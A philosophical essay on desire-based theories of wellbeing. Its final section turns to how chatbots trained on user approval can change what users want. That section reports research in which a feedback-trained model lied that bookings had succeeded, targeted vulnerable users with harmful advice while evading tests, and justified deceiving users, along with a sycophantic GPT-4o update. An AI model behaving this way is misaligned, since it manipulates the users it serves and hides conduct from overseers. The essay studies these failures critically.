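A burn, a cramp and a migraine don't feel much alike. Parfit suggested in 1984 that they share a relation to our desires. People want a pain to stop while they are having it, and the more they want this, the worse the pain is. Pleasures are experiences that people want while they are having them. Parfit knew that this stretches the ordinary meanings of "pain" and "pleasure". Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. It would be odd to call the torment more pleasant, so Parfit says only that Freud's life went better if it went as he preferred.

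Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, defends this theory against two rivals. The first is that pleasure is a distinctive sensation, like the sensation of red. But basking in the sun and solving a sudoku don't seem to share one. The second is that pleasantness is a quality that very different experiences can have, just as very different sounds can be loud. Heathwood objects that many people can't bear the sound of fingernails on a blackboard, while others don't mind it. If the unpleasantness were in the sound, the people who don't mind it would be making a mistake. Similarly, someone may like a perfume at first and feel sick of it an hour later, although it smells the same, because she no longer wants to be smelling it.

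The theory has to specify that the person wants the sensation for how it feels. Roger Crisp imagines someone who has never been in serious pain and briefly wants to feel it, without enjoying it. Sobel (2011) replies in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that this person wants the pain because it is new to him, not because of how it feels.

If the theory is right, a helper can relieve pain by stopping either the sensation or the aversion to it. Some patients on morphine say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, and on this theory nothing bad is left. The second-order veto failed because it didn't count the aversion to the sensation.

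Kahane (2009) shows that someone can accept much of this without concluding that pain is bad simply because people dislike it. Perhaps a pain is bad only if the person dislikes it, but it is bad because of how it feels. Her dislike could then be a condition of the pain's badness, much as Ronnie's liking for dancing was a condition of his reason to go to the party. On both views, the patient on morphine has nothing left to complain of.

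### Whether enjoyment brings desires back into reasons

Suppose someone choosing an ice cream is in the mood for chocolate rather than vanilla. Value-based theorists usually say that he has more reason to choose chocolate because he will enjoy it more, not because it is objectively the better flavour. But if the desire theory of pleasure is right, this explanation still relies on a desire, as Copp and Sobel objected.

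Sobel (2005) makes this point against Scanlon and Parfit in *Pain for Objectivists*, and concludes that nobody has yet offered a plausible alternative to the view that desires ground our reasons in matters of taste. Heathwood points out that this matters beyond taste, because once we admit that desires give some reasons, it becomes more tempting to think that they give all of them. If they did, someone who doesn't care about other people might have no reason to treat them well.

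Although Heathwood accepts the desire theory of pleasure, he thinks value-based theorists can answer the challenge. One of his replies is that the relevant desire lies in the future, since it matters whether the customer will want the taste while he is eating, not what he wants at the counter. The main arguments for desire-based theories can't rely on future desires, because they assume that a reason must be able to move a person now, at least after careful thought. A desire he will only have later might not move him today.

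Heathwood's other reply is that the desire is only one part of enjoyment. If W. D. Ross was right that knowledge is good for people, they have a reason to read the newspaper. Knowledge requires truth, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to make more things true. Likewise, experiencing a taste while wanting it may be worth pursuing, although neither the taste nor the wanting would be worth pursuing on its own.

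The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on how desire-based theorists have argued for their view. But it gives desires a larger role than one would expect from Quinn or Raz. Sobel has since defended the "Modest Claim", that people's attitudes for or against their options help to ground reasons in matters of taste, provided they understand what the options are like. Heathwood's analysis comes close to this claim if desires count as helping to ground reasons by being an essential part of enjoyment.

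In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit no longer treated the attitude that makes a sensation painful as a desire. He called it disliking, and he thought that we have no reasons to like or dislike sensations. Someone in pain usually also wants not to be having a sensation she dislikes, but Parfit regarded that as a separate attitude. She gets what she wants if the sensation stops or if she stops disliking it, whereas a dislike can't be fulfilled. She can also want to avoid next week's pain, but she can't dislike it until she feels it. If Parfit is right, the customer's enjoyment can give him a reason without involving any desire.

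Sobel replies that these contrasts show only that disliking a sensation differs from wanting to be rid of a sensation one dislikes. Disliking could still be another kind of desire, directed at a present sensation. It is also hard to say what liking chocolate more than vanilla could be if it isn't at least accompanied by preferring the taste of chocolate. Heathwood adds that nobody can like an experience without being aware of it, which suggests that liking consists of awareness and something else, most naturally a desire.

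Even if Parfit is right that liking isn't a desire, the distinction doesn't fully support his position. He accepts that people like some sensations for no reason, and that liking them gives people reasons. Sobel thinks this concedes much of the dispute, which was about whether attitudes we have no reason to hold can give us reasons.

### Agony that someone does not yet mind

In his main argument against basing reasons on desires, Parfit imagines a man who knows that some future event will put him in agony. Even after thinking carefully about all the facts, the man has no desire to avoid it. When the agony comes, he will desperately want it to stop, but he doesn't care about that now. He surely has a reason to prevent it, for example by arranging for an anaesthetic. But if reasons depend on what he wants now, he has none. Parfit called this argument decisive.

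Many desire-based theorists accept that some people may have no reason to be moral, but hardly any would accept that someone may have no reason to avoid agony. They could reply that no real person would be indifferent to agony if he imagined it vividly enough. Sidgwick wrote that people who are indifferent to such pain have "foreseen but not fore felt" it, and that a vivid impression of it would make most of them care. But he didn't think this would work for everyone, and Sobel doesn't rely on this reply.

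Instead, Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle: if a person will have a reason later to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Once the man is in agony, his aversion to it will give him a reason to end it, so he has a reason now to arrange the anaesthetic. The principle requires only that people take their later concerns into account, whatever those turn out to be.

Parfit calls people who base reasons on desires "subjectivists", and stipulates that they may appeal only to present desires. Sobel sees no good ground for this restriction, because a person lasts through time and her concerns next year will be as much hers as her concerns today. Thomas Nagel wondered whether someone who must respect her own future concerns must also respect other people's. Sobel replies that other people's concerns aren't hers. If a theory that counts future desires no longer deserves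 the name "subjectivism", he would rather give up the name than stop counting them.

Heathwood thinks the disagreement is about more than a name. Parfit also describes a smoker who doesn't care about her later life and wouldn't start to care however long she deliberated. If her future desires give her a reason to quit, she has that reason no matter what she cares about now, which sounds like the view that subjectivists reject. Sobel can accept that she has this reason only by giving up the idea, associated with Bernard Williams, that a reason must be able to motivate a person who deliberates well from her present concerns, and he is willing to give it up. So the agony argument seems to work against theories that count only present desires, but it doesn't rule out a theory on which every reason comes from something the person wants at some time.

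Such a theory needs a more exact principle, and Sobel admits that his own wording is an "unhappily vague placeholder". If the man has the anaesthetic, he will never be in agony, so he will never have the aversion that was supposed to give him his reason. The principle therefore has to cover reasons he would have if he didn't act. But if it covers every reason a choice would bring about, it may also count the satisfactions he would enjoy after taking a drug that changed everything he wanted.

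### Wanting someone's good as part of loving them

Love seems to require wanting the person you love to do well. It is hard to say that a father loves his daughter if he pays her school fees and remembers her birthdays but wouldn't mind at all if her life fell apart. Wanting someone to do well isn't enough for love, though, since Parfit could want a stranger to recover from an illness without loving him.

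On Heathwood's theory, wanting is similarly an essential part of enjoyment. But enjoying a taste requires getting the taste one wants, whereas parents can love children whose lives are going very badly. Margaret's desire for Michael to be all right is part of her love before anything satisfies it, and may remain so even if nothing ever does.

It is less clear that a love like this is good for the person who has it. In another version of Parfit's example of the parent in exile, the parent wants his children's lives to go well. An avalanche kills one of them, and he never finds out. Parfit says that if only desires about his own life affect his wellbeing, this death isn't bad for him. Still, something would have been missing if he had stopped caring about his children when he crossed the border. A hedonist might reply that he would have been less admirable but no worse off. Someone who thinks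 loving relationships are part of what makes a life go well would say he would have lost one of the best things he had. On either view, he could reasonably refuse to have his love for his children taken away.

A desire-satisfaction theorist could try to explain the value of Margaret's love by another desire. Suppose her frustrated wish for Michael to be all right has a strength of 9. If her desire to go on loving him has a strength of 12, her total is −9 + 12 = +3, and a drug that removed both desires would lower it to 0. But if that desire has a strength of only 5, her total is −4, and the drug would improve her life. So on this theory, her love is valuable only to the extent that she wants to be someone who loves. Most parents rarely think about whether they want that, because they are thinking about their children.

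### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would painlessly replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so he would get more of what he wants over his lifetime if he took the pill.

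Arneson could refuse the pill only because television is a poor substitute for philosophy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the example to rule out that explanation. After taking the new pill, Arneson will want to understand the world. He will leave Sam, his friends and his career, and spend his days happily reading science. Nobody deceives him, and his new life is worthwhile, but it still seems that he could rightly refuse.

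John Rawls complained that theories that recommend such exchanges treat us as "bare persons", who would give up any attachment for enough extra satisfaction. If Arneson loves Sam, he wants to share his life with Sam in particular, not with whoever or whatever it would be most satisfying to want. If he took the pill, his compensation for losing Sam would be things he won't care about until he has stopped caring about Sam.

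A theory based on preferences needs a rule for which of his preferences should decide. Suppose his present attachments have a total strength of 60, and he can satisfy all of them if he refuses the pill. The pill would give him satisfied desires with a total strength of 100, and a stronger pill 150. If he takes either one, he will leave Sam and everything else he now cares about. If he refuses, he has the same desires before and after choosing, so the table counts each of them once.

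| Which desires count | He refuses | He takes the pill | He takes the stronger pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those he has when he chooses | +60 | −60 | −60 |
| Those he has afterwards | +60 | +100 | +150 |
| Both | +60 | +40 | +90 |

Counting only his present desires protects his marriage from both pills. But it gives no weight to anything he will care about later but doesn't care about now, so it gives no reason to object to the agony of Parfit's indifferent man. It can also make present preferences too hard to give up. Dale Dorsey describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that will make her just as keen to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, although she would be equally well off.

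Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, replies with a variation in which Faith would come to prefer being a pilot just by thinking a little longer. It would be strange to tell her that prudence requires her to stop thinking. In another of his cases, Riesen is choosing a colour for his house. He prefers white, would prefer grey if he thought longer, and will be happy with whichever he picks. It would not be a mistake for him to think longer and choose grey. Heathwood concludes that changing our desires to fit the world is as reasonable as changing the world to fit our desires.

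Heathwood's argument about paint is convincing. He chose the example to remove features that might distort our judgement, including a mind-altering pill and a long-held desire. But Riesen loses nothing worth keeping when he stops preferring white, whereas in Arneson's marriage example, the long history that Heathwood removes may be much of what makes the attachment valuable.

If we count only the desires that Arneson will have afterwards, he should take either pill. He should also be grateful if someone forces one on him, as long as his new desires are satisfied. This makes Sam as replaceable as a colour of paint. We could avoid that conclusion by saying that two lives with such different desires can't be compared, but then, as *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* points out, concern for Arneson would give us no reason to stop anyone from slipping the pill into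 his tea.

Counting both sets of desires gives him a reason to refuse the first pill, because losing his attachments counts against taking it. But a large enough gain outweighs that loss. With these numbers, he should leave Sam for any new desires with a total strength above 120. A theorist could move the threshold, but it is hard to see what would justify any particular one, and any finite threshold implies that he should leave Sam for a good enough pill.

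*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* favours views on which it is good to satisfy people's preferences but neutral to create new satisfied ones. One such view counts only the desires Arneson will have whichever option he chooses, so his love for Sam counts and the desires that come from the pill don't. Dorsey similarly thinks that a fact can't count in favour of an action if it counts only because Faith performs that action.

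This view is right about the marriage but wrong about agony. Parfit's indifferent man will be averse to the agony only if he lets it happen, so a rule that ignores all desires that depend on his choice ignores that aversion too. A defender could add that new desires count against an option if frustrated but never count in its favour if satisfied. That deals with both the pill and the agony. But it is Fehige's rule limited to new desires, and it has the same problem with the woman who discovers music.

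A theorist could instead ask how valuable the attachment is. Sam is worth loving, and Arneson would lose that love by taking the pill, however satisfied he might be. This also explains why a person might be better off losing her devotion to a cult or to a violent husband. But someone then has to judge which attachments are valuable, and a helper who never liked Sam might judge badly. The attachment's value may not be enough to explain refusing the pill, since a life spent learning about the world could be just as valuable.

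The best answer seems to be that Arneson's special reason to stay with Sam depends on both the value of the attachment and the fact that he already has it. Plenty of people are as lovable as Sam, but Arneson loves Sam, and his love can be a condition of his having that reason. If Sam turns out to be cruel, Arneson's love gives him no such reason. On this view, adding up desires doesn't settle the matter and hard cases still require judgement, but the view explains why leaving Sam is different from changing one's mind about white paint.

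### A good life that leaves someone cold

Many people find desire theories attractive because they seem to guarantee that what is good for a person will appeal to her. Peter Railton wrote that a view on which a person's good could fail to engage her would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone’s good". Van der Deijl (2022) argues in *Can desire‑satisfaction alienate our good?* that desire theories don't provide this guarantee.

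Ben, a schoolboy in one of his examples, loves computer games and has no wish to study, work or live an adult life. If he does his homework, he will later have a career he has come to want, and more of his desires will be satisfied over his lifetime. So the theory implies that he should choose this future, even though nothing about it appeals to him now. In another example, Sophie is very happy with her new boyfriend. A completely reliable fortune-teller tells her that they will have a miserable marriage, and that she would get far more of what she wants by going back to her ex, an idea she finds extremely unattractive.

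The best reply is that something needs to appeal to a person only at the time it benefits her. When Ben has the career, he will want it. Van der Deijl accepts that desire theories meet this weaker requirement, but he doubts that meeting it achieves much. Sophie would still have to leave someone she loves for someone she doesn't. He compares her with a woman who looks forward to piano lessons but is bored as soon as she starts playing. Under the weaker requirement, the boring lessons can't be good for this woman, yet she seems no more alienated than Sophie. Hedonism can meet the requirement too, because people find their pleasures attractive while they are having them.

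The reply supports the claim that Ben's career will be good for him. As van der Deijl agrees, it would be too strict to require that the career appeal to Ben in advance, since the same requirement would imply that schooling can't benefit children who see no point in it. But the reply is weaker in Sophie's case. The prediction of a miserable marriage gives her a serious reason to leave, but her present love is more than a poor forecast of what she will want later, and by leaving she would lose something that Ben doesn't lose when he puts down his game.

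### Protecting a desire that nobody can satisfy

Suppose Daniel could get Margaret so absorbed in a television serial that she stopped thinking about Michael and, after a few months, stopped caring what became of him. She would lose a frustrated desire of strength 9 and might gain a satisfied one of strength 6. Her total would rise from −9 to +6 on the summative theory, and from −9 to 0 on Fehige's view. A helper who aimed only at more satisfaction or less frustration would think he had done well.

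Daniel should protect her concern for Michael even though he can't satisfy it. He can still ease the distress that comes with it by sitting with her when she wakes in the night, helping her write to Michael, or asking the doctor about something to help her sleep. If she sleeps better and still asks in the morning whether Michael has phoned, the treatment has relieved her distress without removing her concern. If news that he had found a job would no longer please her, the treatment has also weakened her concern for him.

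Most of her desires don't need this protection. If her craving for cigarettes vanished overnight, she might miss the enjoyment, but she would lose little else as long as she still met her friend at the bench. Daniel doesn't have to keep every attachment alive, either. If Michael keeps taking her money and she decides to have less to do with him, that is her decision, and she may still love him from a distance. But if she stops mentioning him because the staff change the subject whenever she does, Daniel should worry, as he should have when Joyce stopped asking to go into the garden. He could start by asking her how Michael is.

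## AI systems that can change what their users want

Michael talks to a companion chatbot, a program that replies like a friend or partner. In the spring he talked to it for half an hour most evenings. By the autumn it was four hours a night, and he had asked the company to lift its daily limit. If the company aimed to satisfy Michael's desires, it would lift the limit. But he didn't want this in the spring, and talking to the chatbot may have made him want it.

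Daniel can also change what Margaret wants, but it takes effort, and he usually knows that he is doing it. A company's chatbot can change what its users want without anyone having planned it.

### How approval can reward changing the user

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train the model further so that people like its replies. If the developers use feedback from the chatbot's users, the training works roughly like this.

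1. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or the company treats a long conversation as a sign of approval.
2. The developers turn this feedback into a number, called the reward.
3. They adjust the model so that replies like the ones that earned a high reward become more likely.
4. Some replies earn a high reward by being useful. Others earn it by changing the user's mood, his beliefs or what he wants from the conversation. The training reinforces both in the same way.
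5. If the reward includes ratings from later conversations, the training can favour a reply that the user likes less today but that makes him easier to please tomorrow.

A dependent user may rate the chatbot more highly because he is relieved to be back. He may also resent it and give it low ratings, in which case the training would discourage dependence. It takes experiments to find out how people react.

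Dependent users also have more influence on training because they talk more. If ten users in a hundred talk for four hours a day and the other ninety for half an hour, the ten account for 40 of the 85 hours of conversation. If everyone gives the same number of ratings per hour, nearly half the ratings come from a tenth of the users, and the next version of the chatbot will suit them.

Companies have deliberately trained companion chatbots for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and others describe how the Chai app used signs of engagement to choose between possible replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. As with Priya's feed, the extra time doesn't show that the users were better off.

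Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a similar problem for general-purpose assistants. Suppose developers reward an assistant for how well it carries out each instruction, and train it to maximize the total. It could raise the total by persuading users to give it easier instructions, much as Daniel could earn his bonus by talking residents out of difficult wishes. Tan and colleagues suggest building assistants that prefer to carry out the instructions they have as well as possible, but have no preference between one series of instructions and another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

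### Which Michael should score the outcome?

In the usual mathematical model of such training, a system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The function R never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers his preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as s. Michael can therefore score the same evening differently in different states of mind, and someone has to choose which scores to use.

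Suppose the chatbot talks to Michael on two evenings. On each, it can end the conversation after half an hour or draw it out until two in the morning. Michael as he was in the spring rates a short conversation 4 and a long one −1, because it leaves him tired the next day. But one long conversation is enough to make him dependent, and dependent Michael rates a short conversation 0 and a long one 10. The table shows the totals for two short conversations and for two long ones, leaving out mixtures, which never score best.

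| Who scores the evenings | Two short conversations | Two long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Michael as he is on each evening | 4 + 4 = 8 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| Michael as he ends up | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Michael as he was at the start | 4 + 4 = 8 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

Scoring each evening by what Michael wants that evening, though it seems natural, favours the long conversations, because the high scores he gives once he is dependent more than make up for the first bad night. Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained on clicks score in roughly this way. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. His total is positive from the third one onwards, so the system gains by converting him.

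Judging everything by Michael's final desires is worse still, because it ignores that he originally didn't want this. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the common method of training language models on people's judgements of replies after reading them. Readers may prefer a reply because it is better, or because it flatters them or hides something they would object to.

Going by what Michael wanted in the spring gives the right answer here, but relying on a person's initial wants can also trap him in them. If someone begins therapy with a chatbot while endorsing an unhealthy habit of thought, a system that goes by his initial views will keep encouraging the habit, even if he would have come to question it. Relying on initial wants can also lead a person into a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Their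 assistant motivates him to become one, he finds that he can't stand it, and the assistant keeps him at it because that is what he wanted at the start.

The number of evenings counted in training also matters. Over one evening, a short conversation scores 4 and a long one scores −1. Over ten evenings, short conversations total 40 and long ones total 89. Carroll and colleagues prove that this holds more generally in simple cases where a system can change someone permanently. If his average score after the change is higher than any average the system could achieve without it, changing him will give the higher total over a long enough period. Even a tiny difference is enough. If Michael, once dependent, scored long conversations at only 4.1, making him dependent would give the higher total once training counted 52 evenings.

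Training that looks only one evening ahead has its own problem, because it ignores how tonight's reply affects tomorrow's reward. Suppose flattering Michael gets a reward of 5 tonight but makes him trust the chatbot less, so that tomorrow's reply gets only 2, while honesty gets 4 each evening. A short-sighted system will flatter him, but one that counts both evenings will be honest, because honesty gets a total of 8 and flattery gets 7. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored looking further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

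They examine four other answers. One scores each evening by what Michael would have wanted by then if the chatbot had never existed. But if he would have drifted into heavier drinking, the evening is scored by the desires of a Michael who drinks more. Another forbids the system to change him at all, which would also rule out teaching him anything that altered what he wanted. A third treats one version of him as the right one, which works if the developers choose well but gives them no method for choosing.

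The fourth is their own proposal. Every version of Michael that the system could bring about must rate the outcome at least as highly as having no chatbot. Among the options that pass this test, the system picks one where no other passing option would be better for one version without being worse for another. If having no chatbot scores 0 for everyone, the two long conversations fail because the Michael of the spring rates them −2. The two short ones pass because he rates them 8 and dependent Michael rates them 0.

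Instead of the long conversations, the chatbot might firmly push Michael to attend a group for people who want to stop drinking. He resents the push at first (−1) and would rather have a pleasant chat (4). After one meeting, he values the group highly (10) and sees no point in pleasant chats (0). These are the same numbers as before, so any rule based only on them will treat the two cases alike. A rule that stops the chatbot from making Michael dependent will also stop it from getting him to the group. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling one of their examples so that the influence seems desirable.

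So somebody has to judge the change itself, as with Arneson's pill. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score changes in themselves might help, though their framework doesn't do this directly. In the spring, Michael could then have said that he didn't want to become someone who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning. This would help if he thought of it in time, but by autumn he may approve of how he has changed. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self should count.

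### Training on ratings in practice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users, in conversations with about 128,000 different openings. These users talked about their problems, asked to book a trip, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics.

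Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users who were tempted to use drugs or steal. When the booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in this weather.

All the simulated users in these runs gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So Williams and colleagues repeated the conversations about personal problems with only 2 per cent of users rating this way. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful advice, while it treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this. The researchers had told the model that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but they report that the result doesn't depend on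 this.

The remedies they tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking.

These experiments involved no real people, and most of them show a model exploiting weaknesses that the users already had. The conversations about trying something harmful come closest to showing a model that changes its users. The simulated user might go ahead, enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly, but Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over longer stretches of up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm. The experiments therefore demonstrate the first four steps above much better than the fifth.

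In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more flattering, validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update beforehand had liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

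OpenAI changed several things at once and published no estimate of how much the ratings contributed, so the case is weaker evidence than an experiment. The update was also withdrawn too soon to show whether flattery makes people dependent. But the case shows that a company can test an update on users, find that they like it, and still have to withdraw it within days.

### What a month with a chatbot does to people

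In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal calculations to vary how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which each participant talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

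In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people 6.04 points sadder when conversations ended and 5.83 points more inclined to seek an AI companion in future. They had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health.

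Twenty-three per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which resembles Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction. About one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects, and the most effusive version put people off.

"Wanting" here means feeling sad when conversations ended, which is very different from craving a drug. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and a difference of six points in a hundred is modest. The findings still matter for training, because developers usually collect ratings on single conversations, which is when warmth appeals most. These ratings therefore overstate how much people will keep liking a warm chatbot, and they don't measure how attached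 people will become.

Even one conversation can affect what people choose next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes of text messages, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments.

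The participants got more emotional support from the chatbot than they had expected, so many of them may have learned something rather than been manipulated. Talking to a person likewise made people more likely to choose a person. But chatbots are available at any hour, unlike sympathetic strangers, so in ordinary life people will get far more experience of chatbots. Shi and colleagues also found that people rated the chatbot's support above the human's only if they had chosen the chatbot in the first place. Someone who wants a human and gets a chatbot may therefore come to choose chatbots without having had better support.

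For a longer test, Shi and colleagues used a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI only when the conversations became personal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported on the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It found that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month more emotionally dependent on it (with a regression coefficient of 0.10) and lonelier (0.03), after adjusting for their initial levels of dependence and loneliness.

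The researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether people used text or voice, but not how long they talked. Lonely people may talk for longer, and the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison. The questions that *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists as registered in advance are also about voice and topic. People assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations made people rely on the chatbot more. The average participant also talked for only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone like Michael.

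Researchers who follow people for longer have to give up some experimental control. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. But nearly two thirds of the users had dropped out, and people whose friendships were already failing may have been more likely to keep using the service.

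Other studies have found that AI companions can benefit their users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students who received a companion designed to support wellbeing ended up better off than students who didn't. It also describes a study in which texting a companion every day reduced loneliness, but less than texting another student did. The students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

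Together, these studies support the claim that chatbots can change what people want, at least a little and within weeks. They don't show that the change usually leaves people worse off. No one has yet followed a single system through every step, from training on real users' approval to users becoming dependent on it and rating it more highly as a result.

### Other things the chatbot could aim at

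If the chatbot follows Michael's latest request, it will give him his four hours, or five if he asks for them. Its developers could instead have it aim for what he would want if he were well informed and had thought it over. He may not realise how long he talks, or that the company trains the chatbot on what keeps people talking. If he would want to cut down after learning this, the chatbot should help him do so.

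Tan and colleagues think that this aim works when preferences change because people learn something or reason better. But the aim doesn't settle what to do when someone's informed preferences themselves change. Suppose that in the spring, after careful thought, Michael would have chosen to keep up with his old colleagues, but in the autumn, just as well informed, he would choose the chatbot. Neither choice is a mistake that more information would correct, so the developers still have to decide whether to follow his spring preference or his autumn one.

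They could aim at his wellbeing, regardless of what he wants. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that we should judge systems by what they add to people's lasting ability to flourish. She warns that a system can become "highly effective at satisfying wants it helps to induce". On this view, the company should find out whether Michael is sleeping, whether he is drinking less and whether he still sees anyone. If he drinks on the nights he doesn't talk to the chatbot, four hours of conversation may be the best thing available to him at the moment.

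Wellbeing is much harder to measure than approval, though. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a warm chatbot made people more attached but had no measurable effect on their health, so the health scores alone gave a developer no reason to prefer either style. And if the company trains the chatbot to improve Michael's answers to a wellbeing questionnaire, the chatbot is rewarded for anything that improves them, including persuading him to expect less.

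Tan and colleagues would instead align a system with the norms that suit its role. They say a good general-purpose assistant would not assume that it knows what the person wants. It would help them make hard choices with good information, but would not try to optimise their life. If a request conflicted with the values behind it, the assistant would give priority to the values. It would also leave room for those values to change, without manipulating them. If Michael has said that he misses his colleagues, such an assistant might mention it when he asks for a fifth hour.

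Someone who favours preferences could reply that these norms matter only because people want their assistants to behave this way. Tan and colleagues can accept that people's judgements are the evidence for the norms. Their point is that asking paid raters whether a reply is honest or harmless is different from asking whether they enjoyed it. The approach also has a practical advantage. A chatbot can influence Michael for months, but it usually has no information about the stranger who rates its replies. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

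But Michael's chatbot is supposed to be a companion, and it is less clear what a good companion does. Friends sometimes talk until two in the morning, whereas a therapist stops after fifty minutes. A company could choose whichever role suits its business and follow that role's norms faithfully. Tan and colleagues think society will have to decide on the norms collectively. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and others argue that developers of systems with which people have lasting relationships have to consider how the relationship changes the user's preferences. They list some of the conflicts this creates, such as the one between comfort now and wellbeing later.

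Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mixes these aims. It says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". So Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn how. If someone relies on it for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources. The constitution also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, which appeals to both a role and the user's welfare.

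OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, say that the assistant is there to help users and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In October 2025 the company added a section, "Respect real-world ties", meant to stop its models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Under either set of rules, a chatbot could keep Michael company this evening but shouldn't try to make him need it. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, people who used AI for company or support mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so rules like these may cover more of them than rules for companion apps would. But a chatbot may still break a written rule if its training rewards doing so. OpenAI's rules already warned against flattery when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

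### Whether to overrule Michael

Michael is an adult, and nobody has asked the company to decide how he spends his evenings. His neighbour watches television for four hours a night, and no one proposes to limit that. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their romantic relationships with AI companions had been good for them. One woman said her companion helped her keep taking her medication. But a man who had learned to manage stress with his companion's help stopped taking his medication and gave up therapy. He may have made a serious mistake, or he may no longer have needed either, and a company with only his messages to go on couldn't be sure which.

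Giving the chatbot the job of protecting users could make matters worse. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always defended its harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive the user for their own benefit. Such written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. Even so, a system that overrules people for their own good needs to be right about what is good for them, and this model had learned to describe whatever earned a reward as good for the user.

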